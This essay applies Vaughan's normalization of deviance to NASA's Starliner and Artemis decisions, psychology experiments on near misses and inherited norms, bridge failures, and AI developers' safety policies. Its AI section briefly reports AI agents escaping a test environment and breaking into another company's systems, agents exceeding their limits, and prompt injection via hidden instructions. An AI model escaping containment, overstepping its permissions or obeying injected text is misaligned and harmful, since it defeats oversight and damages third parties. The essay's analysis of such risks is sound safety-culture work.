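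Another change probably did more to prevent a repeat of January 2003. NASA gave crews a boom with sensors for inspecting the heat shield in orbit. It also made the inspection a routine part of each flight, so engineers no longer had to prove that they needed pictures.

The shuttle flew 22 times from STS-114 until its retirement in 2011, and NASA lost no more crews. That record can't show that the reforms worked, because even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of losing its crew, NASA would have had about an 80 percent chance of completing all 22 safely.

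### Starliner

NASA's later spacecraft raise the same problem, because nobody can fly a new vehicle without accepting some anomalies. To tell reasoned acceptance from drift, it helps to ask whether engineers have found the cause of an anomaly, made a change that should reduce the anomaly, and checked on the next flight whether they were right.

By these standards, NASA did badly with Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Under the Commercial Crew Program, NASA buys such flights from companies instead of running the spacecraft itself. Thrusters failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. After the first flight, NASA declared a high-visibility close call, its label for a prominent event that could have become a serious accident, and planned a review of Boeing's workplace culture.

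On June 5, 2024, Starliner took off with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward or fully control which way it pointed. It docked after four of the five were working again. NASA brought the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX spacecraft.

The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the 312-page investigation that NASA released in February 2026. Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, the temperatures engineers had shown they could withstand. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight anyway, "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also criticized the inquiries into the first two flights. In a letter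 quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), he wrote that investigators had often stopped at the immediate cause, or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". Some of the investigators' diagnoses were also wrong.

NASA had a good reason to persist, because with two kinds of spacecraft it could still reach the station if it had to ground one. But the investigators listed the program's desire for two successful providers as a root cause because it led people to accept more risk. NASA conceded that this goal had influenced engineering decisions. The other two root causes were NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the program, which left it knowing too little about the vehicle, and poor systems engineering at Boeing.

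Only part of this is normalization of deviance. The repeated acceptance of thruster failures fits Vaughan's account well. NASA's limited knowledge of the vehicle does not, because the engineers in that account who accepted O-ring erosion knew the joint in detail. Starliner also had no long run of successful flights to reassure anyone. It had flown only twice before, with problems both times.

Starliner faced schedule pressure, as earlier programs had. In the five years before the crewed flight, it was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months. The burden of proof had also shifted again. Some of the people investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe for the return, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared arguing the opposing case to "pushing a rock uphill".

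The meetings were angry and badly organized, but this time the doubters won and the capsule returned without a crew. Doubters had lost in the teleconference before Challenger's launch and in the meetings during Columbia's last flight. On the way down, a thruster in the crew capsule failed, leaving no backup for one direction of control. The investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster would have killed a crew. NASA did not know this would happen when it decided, but it had treated its uncertainty about the thrusters as a reason not to put people on board.

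NASA had classed the uncrewed flight of 2019 as a close call, but it did not classify the crewed flight while it was in progress. In December 2025, members of NASA's outside safety panel said that classifying the flight early would have made it clearer who should decide on the return. NASA declared a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. The investigators wanted the declaration partly so that the event would go into NASA's mishap database, where later engineers could find it.

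The cause of the thruster failures was still unknown that month, according to Central Florida Public Media (2026). Isaacman said that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it understood and corrected the problem. He also began to reverse part of the 1990s policy. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that NASA planned to turn contractor posts back into civil service jobs to recover lost engineering skills.

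### The Artemis heat shield

NASA handled the heat shield of its Orion capsule more carefully, although the decision was at least as controversial. Orion is the crew vehicle of the Artemis program, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon. Its shield is made of Avcoat, which protects the capsule by slowly charring and wearing away. After Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in late 2022, NASA found that pieces of the charred layer had broken off instead of wearing away as predicted.

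The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also describes unexpected melting and erosion around the bolts that join the capsule to its service module, which opened a gap and let more heat into the bolts. Engineers changed the bolt design slightly and filled the gaps with extra protective material. As of May 2024, they had not chosen a remedy for the heat shield and were considering a new design or a different path through the atmosphere.

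In December 2024, NASA announced that gas had formed inside the Avcoat as it heated up, could not escape fast enough, and cracked the charred layer. Engineers had reproduced the effect in ground tests. NASA decided to keep the shield it had already built for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, and to change the reentry path so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracks. Replacing the shield would presumably have delayed the mission, so NASA had a reason to keep it besides the engineering analysis.

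One critic, Charles Camarda, an engineer and former astronaut who had flown on STS-114, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to risk a crew, and that it was repeating the reasoning that came before the shuttle accidents. The situation did resemble the ones before those accidents, because a heat shield had behaved in a way its designers did not intend, the capsule had landed safely, and NASA was going to fly the same kind of shield again, this time with a crew.

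But NASA stopped to find a cause, tested its explanation on the ground, and changed the flight in a way that ought to reduce the damage, instead of relying only on the fact that Artemis I had survived. With foam and O-rings, managers had usually flown again with an untested explanation or none. The critics could still be right that the explanation was incomplete, since even a thorough investigation can reach the wrong answer. That would be an error of engineering judgment, and independent tests would remedy it better than trying to change the agency's culture.

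Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and its four astronauts landed safely on April 10. The safe landing alone would have been weak evidence for NASA's explanation of the Artemis I heat shield damage, but engineers also inspected the shield. NASA (2026) reported that much less charred material had broken off than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and that this matched the ground tests. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026) credits the new trajectory. NASA had blamed the old trajectory, so the reduced damage supports its explanation, though the evidence comes from one flight and an early inspection. NASA planned to take samples from the shield and X-ray it that summer, which could reveal cracks that surface photographs would miss.

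The next crewed flight, Artemis III, is due in 2027. According to WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*, the mission will test equipment and docking without going to the Moon. If its heat shield loses a little more material than Artemis II's did, managers could compare it with the much worse damage on Artemis I and call it an improvement, though the original prediction would be the better comparison.

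## Experiments on near misses and inherited norms

NASA's case histories alone can't show whether safe flights made people less careful, or whether newcomers learned a lower standard from their colleagues, because the agency's budget, schedule and staff changed at the same time as its standards. Psychologists have studied both questions in experiments, where they could vary one thing at a time. Before turning to those experiments, it helps to calculate how much a run of safe flights can prove.

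### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, and that one flight's outcome has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often ask how high *p* could be before such a record became very unlikely, and they commonly draw the line at 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

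*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For long records it is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Record without a disaster | *n* | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights before Challenger's last | 24 | 11.7% |
| Shuttle flights between the two accidents | 87 | 3.4% |
| Bipod foam losses that managers knew of before Columbia's last flight | 4 | 53% |

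The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle's record was compatible with a risk as high as one in nine per flight, but also with a risk close to zero. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for some 820 years, to rule out a risk above the 1 in 100,000 that its managers believed in.

The third row is the one that mattered most when NASA decided how to treat the foam loss of October 2002. Managers pointed to more than a hundred safe flights, but a flight on which the bipod ramp stayed intact was no test of what would happen when it broke. They knew of four relevant tests. (Counting the two harmless losses that investigators found later lowers the bound only to 39 percent.)

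These figures make NASA's flight record look like stronger evidence of safety than it was, because the flights were not identical trials. Challenger's joints were at 31°F on its last flight, and NASA had no earlier flights at that temperature, so the formula gives no upper limit on the failure rate there. The formula also assumes that the flights were independent, and they were not. If a design has a flaw that appears only in the cold, every warm flight will pass for the same reason, so the hundredth adds little evidence beyond the tenth.

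Drift makes this worse. At the swimming pool from the first section, each level of crowding is tried only once before the next increase. After one safe trial, the upper bound on the chance of an accident is still 95 percent. A safe day at 22 swimmers per lifeguard is some evidence that 24 is safe, but much weaker evidence that 39 is. The inference works better in the other direction, since a pool that had been safe for years at 39 would almost certainly be safe at 22. An organization that keeps relaxing a standard is always relying on the weaker inference, from milder conditions to harsher ones.

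### Near misses

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. A hurricane that turns away at the last moment is a near miss for the town in its path. The event is good news because the town survived, but bad news because it showed that hurricanes can come that way.

Feeling safer after a near miss isn't always an error, because how much a sensible person should worry depends on what she believed beforehand. An engineer might think that foam will come off on one flight in 100 and that half of such losses would be fatal, which makes the risk 1 in 200 per flight. Foam then comes off and does no harm. If her first figure rested on the equivalent of 100 flights' experience and her second was little more than a guess, then by standard probability theory she should roughly double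 the first, to 2 percent, and lower the second from a half to a third. Her estimate of the overall risk should rise by about 30 percent, to 1 in 150. With different starting beliefs, it could fall. If she had already expected foam to come off on every flight, she would learn only that this loss was harmless, and her estimate should go down.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, management researchers at Georgetown University, tested how people respond to near misses. In the first experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager who failed differed significantly from both.

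The strongest sign of bias here is the gap between the ratings for the near miss and the failure, because only chance separated the two. The similar ratings for the near miss and the success are weaker evidence, since a fair judge would give all three managers the same rating if luck decided the outcome. An organization with this bias will investigate the unlucky manager and promote the lucky one, although both took the same gamble.

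The second set of experiments tested what people would do next. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover day by day and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. The student participants' payoffs depended on the mission. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often because the situation felt safer to them.

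Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had simply calculated a lower probability of failure, as the engineer above did. They concluded that this was not the main explanation. People's sense of danger fell, although they had not necessarily changed the number they would give for the probability. A review process that relies on written risk estimates can miss this change, because people can become more willing to accept a risk while their estimate of it stays the same. In October 2002, the tank project's estimate of the chance of foam loss stayed the same, and the next flight went ahead.

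A near miss can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they think of it. The 2012 experiments covered a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. When people thought of the near miss as a disaster that had not happened, they underestimated the danger and took more risk. Thinking of it as a disaster that had almost happened had the opposite effect.

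Two further hurricane experiments, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), had similar results. People who learned of an earlier near miss that had done no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who had no such information or who learned of a near miss with vivid bad consequences. The groups did not differ in their general appetite for risk. Learning of a harmless near miss made people more optimistic, and this accounted for the effect on their decisions.

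The distinction fits NASA's record. In 1988, booster debris tore a tile off Atlantis, and NASA dealt with the source of the debris. After foam strikes, it mostly just patched the dents. Both kinds of strike showed that debris could hit the heat shield, but only the missing tile looked like a near disaster.

Most of this work comes from Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators, but a different team found something similar among pilots. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes research on how well-known biases affect pilots' views of past flights. Pilots let the outcome of a flight influence their judgment of the decisions made during it, and they viewed flights that ended in a close call much as they viewed flights that went well. This supports Dillon and Tinsley's first finding, about how people judge a near miss, more strongly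 than their second, about what people do afterwards.

There is also some evidence from real organizations. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied the safety records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 with Dillon and Tinsley. Airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning. Part of their reasoning, according to a summary by Georgetown's McDonough School of Business, is that success leads decision-makers to settle into routines and look less hard for improvements. Madsen has also studied two decades of NASA's uncrewed missions. People at the agency reported fewer near misses when its safety climate was poor, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, though that is presumably when the agency most needed the reports.

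The experiments support one link in Vaughan's explanation by showing that a near miss can make the next risk feel smaller, even to people who work in the space program. But the participants read a paragraph about a near miss and then made a choice about an invented rover, whereas Lawrence Mulloy had studied real O-rings for three years and had to defend each decision at a formal review. The experiments don't show whether formal reviews would correct the effect by making somebody write down the reasons, or strengthen it by turning one near miss into a precedent.

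### Passing a norm to newcomers

The standard laboratory method for studying inherited norms uses an illusion in which a small, still point of light in a dark room seems to move. Nobody can check how far, so people rely on each other, and a group that gives its estimates aloud soon settles on a shared range.

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the illusion in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition*. Each group initially included one to three plants, people secretly working for the experimenters. The plants said that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people judging alone said about 4. After each round of judgments, the experimenters replaced one member with a newcomer. Before long all the plants had gone, then everyone who had heard them, leaving only people who had learned the norm from other learners.

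The exaggerated norm outlasted the plants by several generations, but it fell steadily towards the ordinary estimate. Even the strongest version, with three plants in a group of four, didn't create a tradition that lasted indefinitely, although Jacobs and Campbell had expected that it might. The number of plants had little clear effect. They thought the norm fell because each newcomer's estimates were a little closer than his elders' to what he saw for himself, and the next newcomer then learned from him.

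In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif (1976) suspected that the norm had collapsed because it was so implausible. It was about four times the natural estimate, and it allowed a range of only an inch, while people normally spread their answers over about seven. They repeated the experiment with plants who used a more believable spread. The plants' answers ranged from 9 to 15 inches in one condition and from 15 to 21 in another, and a third condition had no plants. The participants were boys aged 16 to 19 in groups of four, and each gave 30 estimates aloud per generation before the experimenters replaced one member.

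The table shows the mean estimate in each generation after the last plant left, and how many of the group's estimates were still inside the range the plants had taught.

| Generation without plants | Taught 9–15 inches: mean | Still in range | Taught 15–21 inches: mean | Still in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
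| 6 | 8.2 | 37% | 7.0 | 1% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

Without plants, the groups' means stayed between about 4 and 6 inches throughout.

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever heard a plant give an estimate. In the moderate condition, 72 percent of that generation's estimates were still within the range the plants had invented. This is the clearest evidence, which NASA's history could not provide, that people can adopt a standard from predecessors who had adopted it themselves, with no one present who knows where it came from.

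The more extreme norm disappeared much faster. In each generation, the moderate norm's distance from the natural estimate shrank by about 12 percent, and the extreme norm's by about 22 percent. MacNeil and Sherif concluded that the more arbitrary a norm is under present conditions, the less well newcomers adopt it and the sooner it disappears. This suggests that in a drifting organization, small departures from a sensible standard will last longer than large ones.

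By the eighth generation the differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant, but with only two groups in each condition, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. MacNeil and Sherif also acknowledged that the boys were strangers with nothing at stake, and pointed out that people hold on to political and religious attitudes for generations, even after those attitudes have stopped serving them well.

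They gave one example of the opposite, from the US Army. Before the Second World War, enlisted men addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" The old soldiers taught this to the first wartime recruits with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still did it. A very large influx of newcomers can end a norm, particularly if they have no reason of their own to keep it up.

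### When the norm belongs to the job

The sociologist Lynne Zucker thought these norms faded because participants treated them as one person's opinion. Her 1977 paper, *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the same illusion but varied how official the other person's judgments seemed. In the weakest version, participants just heard that person's estimates. In a stronger one, Zucker presented the task as the work of an organization. In the strongest, the other person also held the office of "light operator" in that organization.

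She then measured how uniform the judgments stayed from one generation to the next, how well people maintained them over time, and how firmly they resisted someone who tried to change them. All three increased with the degree of institutionalization. Although the light and the evidence were the same, people kept more closely to a judgment that seemed to come with a position.

In a review ten years later, Zucker (1987) defined an institutional practice as one that people experience as a rule or a plain fact about the world, and that belongs to a formal structure independent of particular people. NASA's categories "accepted risk" and "in family" fit this definition well. An engineer who joined the foam work in 1995 learned from a signed hazard report, rather than from a colleague's opinion, that foam loss was considered tolerable, and the report used a category that had existed before she arrived.

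Zucker's result applies to any standard an organization makes official, including a strict one, so it does not show that formality is dangerous. Making a standard official also does not guarantee that people will follow it, as happened with NASA's rule against debris. Her experiment does not test a conflict between two official sources, such as a specification that forbids foam loss and a series of flight approvals that accept it.

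### Why a standard would move towards danger

None of these experiments produced drift towards danger. The norms either persisted or decayed back to what people would have said without any elders. The same thing happens in experiments where each person learns from the previous person's answers. *Transmitting functions*, a page in the documentation for Dallinger, which is software for running such experiments, summarizes a 2007 example by Michael Kalish and colleagues. People learned how one quantity varied with another, and their test answers were used to train the next person. Over time, the answers converged on what the learners were inclined to believe beforehand.

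A simple model shows what is missing. Let *x* be a group's working standard, measured so that higher numbers are laxer. Let *m* be the standard newcomers would choose on their own, and let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight they give to what their elders accept. If some outside pressure also adds a small amount *b* in each generation, then:

*x*(next) = *w* × *x*(now) + (1 − *w*) × *m* + *b*

Without the pressure, *x* settles at *m*, wherever it started. With the pressure, it settles at *m* + *b*/(1 − *w*). In MacNeil and Sherif's moderate condition, *w* was about 0.88, so a steady push of one inch per generation would eventually move the norm by about eight inches. If people copied their elders perfectly, *w* would be 1, and the norm would keep moving by *b* every generation.

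In this model, inheritance greatly amplifies drift but does not cause it. Newcomers keep each small shift instead of undoing it, so the shifts add up. Zucker's results suggest that official standing raises *w*, which would make the total drift larger.

The near-miss experiments point to one plausible cause of drift. Each harmless escape makes the next risk feel a little smaller, so a group that has inherited a standard becomes willing to go slightly beyond it. Cost and effort are another plausible cause. MacNeil and Sherif describe an experiment on this, *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture* (1971), in which Karl Weick and David Gilfillan had groups of three play a number game. Without talking, each player chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three choices had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. Weick and Gilfillan taught some groups an easy procedure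 and others a complicated one, then replaced the players one at a time over 11 generations.

The groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures would have been just as easy. The groups with a complicated procedure had switched by the fourth generation to an easier one that got the same result, even though the experimenters personally taught every newcomer the official procedure.

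In that game, switching did no harm. Dropping a safety precaution can, but because precautions take effort and their benefit is usually invisible, a group that drops one may notice only the effort it saves. In the light experiments, the natural norm was closer to the truth than the one the plants taught. But in an organization with a tight budget and a fixed launch date, newcomers left to themselves may settle on a laxer standard than the one their cautious predecessors left. The strict standard is then the arbitrary norm that decays, and *m* is the dangerous value. Caution imposed by an accident would fade in the same way once the people who remember the accident have left.

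Writers often equate normalization of deviance with two other theories that describe such pushes. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that managers keep looking for lower costs and workers for less effort. Together they push an activity towards the limit of safe operation, which they may discover only by crossing it. This can happen without anyone explaining away a warning. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called the cause practical drift, in which separate units each adapt the written procedures to their own daily work. Each unit's habits work well enough until the units suddenly depend on one another and find that they are following different rules. The engineers Vaughan studied, by contrast, saw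 a warning, analyzed it together and followed the procedure for accepting it. Rasmussen's theory fits NASA's staff cuts of the 1990s better than Vaughan's does, but hers fits the O-rings best of the three.

### Evidence from other industries

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) is the widest survey of the idea outside the space program. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases, found 147 papers and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in a high-risk industry, leaving out papers that discussed only the shuttle. Fourteen of the 33 were about healthcare, nine about energy, chemicals and other process industries, and the rest about fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting.

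They used these papers to build a model of a cycle in which people depart from a procedure, usually under pressure to produce more, and nothing bad happens. People come to see the risk as smaller, nobody intervenes, and the departure becomes the starting point for the next one. Pressure to produce appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Reduced sensitivity to risk appeared in eight of the nine process-industry papers but only three of the healthcare ones. This difference might be real, or it might only reflect what doctors and nurses are willing to discuss.

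In one example, clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient is fully awake from anesthesia, to get the next operation started. In another, train drivers have changed how they interpret signals so that trains can run faster. On some routes they spend the whole journey under caution signals, and the signals then lose much of their meaning. Most of the examples fit the popular sense of normalization of deviance, so they are weaker evidence for Vaughan's claim, which is about people who follow the rules.

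The review offers little evidence on whether newcomers inherit the lower standard. It cites two healthcare papers for the claim that experienced staff teach shortcuts to new colleagues, but its table lists both as conceptual articles without new data. One study with data, based on interviews with 28 people in aviation, suggests that people may instead lower their standards through their own experience. Experienced pilots had grown used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than less experienced ones, apparently because they had landed safely before.

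Sedlar and colleagues report that 21 of the 33 papers relied on secondary data, and their table classes 13 as conceptual. They acknowledge that they did not grade the papers for quality and that only one person coded the texts. They call their model preliminary and untested.

A more serious problem is that many of the papers with evidence start from something that went wrong, such as the sinking of the Ocean Ranger oil rig, a refinery breakdown, a flooded wastewater plant, a disastrous drug trial or a set of malpractice claims. If investigators found routine shortcuts at nine out of ten plants that had had an explosion, that would suggest the shortcuts were dangerous if only one in ten plants without an explosion took them, but not if nine in ten did. According to one of the papers on the oil and gas industry, shortcuts rarely lead to serious incidents and often help a company meet its targets.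 If so, most normalized deviance never gets into the literature, and the review can't show how dangerous it usually is.

The review does report one study that followed the same organization through good and bad years. In 2013 Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues counted the anomalies that NASA recorded on shuttle missions before and after each accident. NASA recorded many more on the early missions than on those just before the disasters. The researchers thought NASA had mostly got used to problems rather than solved them. A falling count is ambiguous by itself, because engineers also fix problems and a maturing vehicle should produce fewer surprises. It is less ambiguous for the O-rings, because Mulloy said outright that NASA had stopped treating erosion as an anomaly.

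### The thirty-year cycle of bridge failures

Bridge failures over more than a century seem to provide a test. In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major failures had occurred roughly 30 years apart.

| Bridge | Failed | Type | Years since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Iron girder | |
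| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Iron truss | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | Steel box girder | 30 |

Their explanation resembles Vaughan's. The first engineers to build a new type of bridge are careful because they know they don't fully understand it. Their bridges stand up, so their successors build longer and lighter ones, until an effect that was too small to matter in the early designs destroys one. At Tacoma Narrows that effect was the wind, acting on a deck only 8 feet deep across a main span of 2,800 feet.

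Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote widely about failure, took up the pattern in *Design Paradigms* (1994). He suggested that a new generation of engineers takes over about every 30 years and inherits the methods without the doubts. On that basis he expected another major failure around 2000. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June of that year and swayed so badly under the crowd that it closed within days. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians setting it moving sideways. This fits the mechanism fairly well, but nobody was hurt and the bridge didn't fall, so the prediction succeeded only if "failure" means something milder here than it did for the other five.

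The pattern rests on four remarkably even intervals. If someone had fixed the list of bridges in advance, chance would be a poor explanation. But many other bridges have collapsed, including the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, whose collapse killed 46 people in 1967. Sibly and Walker chose their bridges because each extended a type of design that had been working well. Still, anyone who picks five famous failures from a long list has considerable freedom to pick ones that are evenly spaced.

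Another problem with the generational explanation is that engineers do not all retire at once. New ones join every year and work alongside colleagues of all ages, much as newcomers joined Jacobs and Campbell's groups one at a time. Such steady replacement should produce a gradual loss of caution rather than a 30-year cycle. If the cycle is real, it more likely comes from changes in bridge design, because each new type of bridge starts a new run of successes, and engineers of all ages who work on it start learning from the same record.

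## The idea applied to AI developers, 2024–2026

An AI company can build up a misleading record of success much faster than bridge designers, who took decades, because it releases new models every few months and each release without obvious harm adds to the record. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading AI companies are prone to the process Vaughan described at NASA. To their knowledge, they are the first to apply the idea to these companies at length. Their main claim is that a company could complete every one of its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster, without anyone being careless or meaning harm.

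### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues compare the Challenger launch with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in these accidents and look for each in AI development.

**Production pressure.** A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable models, and the United States and China are competing too. Barkett and colleagues say this has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who want to wait must now justify waiting. Their evidence that companies make decisions this way is thin. Three of the four works they cite for it, including a mathematical model of an AI race, date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The pressure itself is easier to document. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI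 released its newest model that November while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public.

**False assurance from past success.** Developers test models on standard sets of problems, called benchmarks, and treat good results as evidence of safety. If a model passes and nothing bad happens after its release, they trust the model and the tests more, and it becomes harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is an awkward example because false assurance develops when nothing goes wrong.

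Structural secrecy may also affect AI developers, because safety researchers, product teams and company leaders have different information and incentives, and a warning may never reach the people who decide on a release. The main evidence is that several safety researchers have resigned and complained publicly. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI in May 2024 and said it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But Leike was an executive as well as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, so leaders may have known his concerns and chosen the products anyway. Resignations like his fit Charles Perrow's objection to Vaughan, that managers used their power over engineers, at least as well as they fit structural secrecy.

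**Outside oversight of AI companies is weak.** The companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether the results allow a release. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. During development, Boeing gave flight-control software more and more authority over the aircraft, and each time someone judged the change acceptable. Barkett and colleagues call this mechanism the "erosion" of oversight. The term fits AI companies less well, because they have never had a regulator as strong as the one Boeing dealt with.

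The argument as a whole has the same problem, because normalization of deviance requires an earlier expectation that people have moved away from, and a standard can be low without anyone having lowered it. Barkett and colleagues recognize that AI has no mature safety standard, and say that industry practice becomes the baseline instead. They also describe conditions that make drift likely, but they don't show that it has happened. Vaughan documented a long series of decisions in which one group of engineers accepted worse and worse damage, and nobody has published a comparable series for an AI company.

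Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that the same signs would appear if companies were learning and adapting under difficult conditions. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning or normal. They also accept that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was, but argue that awareness does not help if the organization stays the same, though they admit this is hard to verify.

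They say their most basic limitation is that the full record exists only after the disaster. This is a little too pessimistic, since Roger Boisjoly and NASA headquarters both had the history of O-ring erosion months before Challenger's last launch. But outsiders could not see that history, and anyone studying an AI company from outside is in the same position.

### Trusting what a model produces

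The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison discussed on his blog. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) worried mainly about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that an AI system will read. The system may then follow those instructions as if they came from its user.

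Rehberger starts from the fact that AI models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Companies still build systems in which a model's output can trigger actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax, and some stop having a person check the output. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

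The norm that companies have departed from is clearer in this version of the argument than in Barkett and colleagues' version, because computer security already had a rule against trusting input from unknown sources. This version is also closer to the popular meaning of normalization of deviance, in which people get used to skipping a precaution they know about.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of security than it was of the shuttle's safety. The calculation of how much a run of successes proves assumed the same chance of failure each time, but an attacker can wait until a system controls something worth stealing.

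In December 2025, Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm that made headlines. The incidents of 2026 are only a partial answer, because they mostly involved agents exceeding their limits rather than attackers giving them instructions. They did show what can happen when unreliable systems have real power.

### Do policy changes follow evidence or competitors?

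Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning before an accident happens, by examining how AI companies revise their published safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the thresholds at which stricter safeguards apply. If its standards are drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench clauses that let it adjust to competitors. Researchers could classify each revision and compare its date with the dates of incidents and competitors' releases.

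NASA's O-rings show that the timing of a change can be misleading. Marshall set its erosion limit in 1984 in response to new damage, and no competitor was involved. The decision would count as learning if judged by its timing, although it made the standard more permissive and ignored the effect of cold. The direction of the change would have been a better clue, but engineers sometimes relax a rule for good reasons, so researchers would also have to check whether the new information justified the new rule.

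The timing of a revision is even harder to interpret in AI, because almost any revision comes soon after both a rival's release and a new finding about risk. If researchers relied on companies' stated reasons instead, they would penalize companies for being honest about competition.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as "High" and "Critical" in cybersecurity, and requires safeguards for models that reach them. The 2025 version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

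The test counts this kind of clause as a sign of drift. Sam Coggins and colleagues, whom Barkett and colleagues cite, went further and concluded in 2025 that the framework did not guarantee any practices for reducing risk. But a clause that permits a lower standard doesn't show that anyone has used it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter requirements and said it would revise the framework again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated from 2023, and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. The announcement followed new safety information and pointed towards more caution, so it fits the prediction for learning, though the text of the revision will be better evidence.

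**Anthropic, February 2026.** Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea of such policies, explains that they were supposed to work as "forcing functions". A company that can't train its next model until the safeguards are ready has a strong reason to finish them.

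Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) quotes the policy's new argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if its leaders judged that two conditions were met, one of which concerns its lead over competitors.

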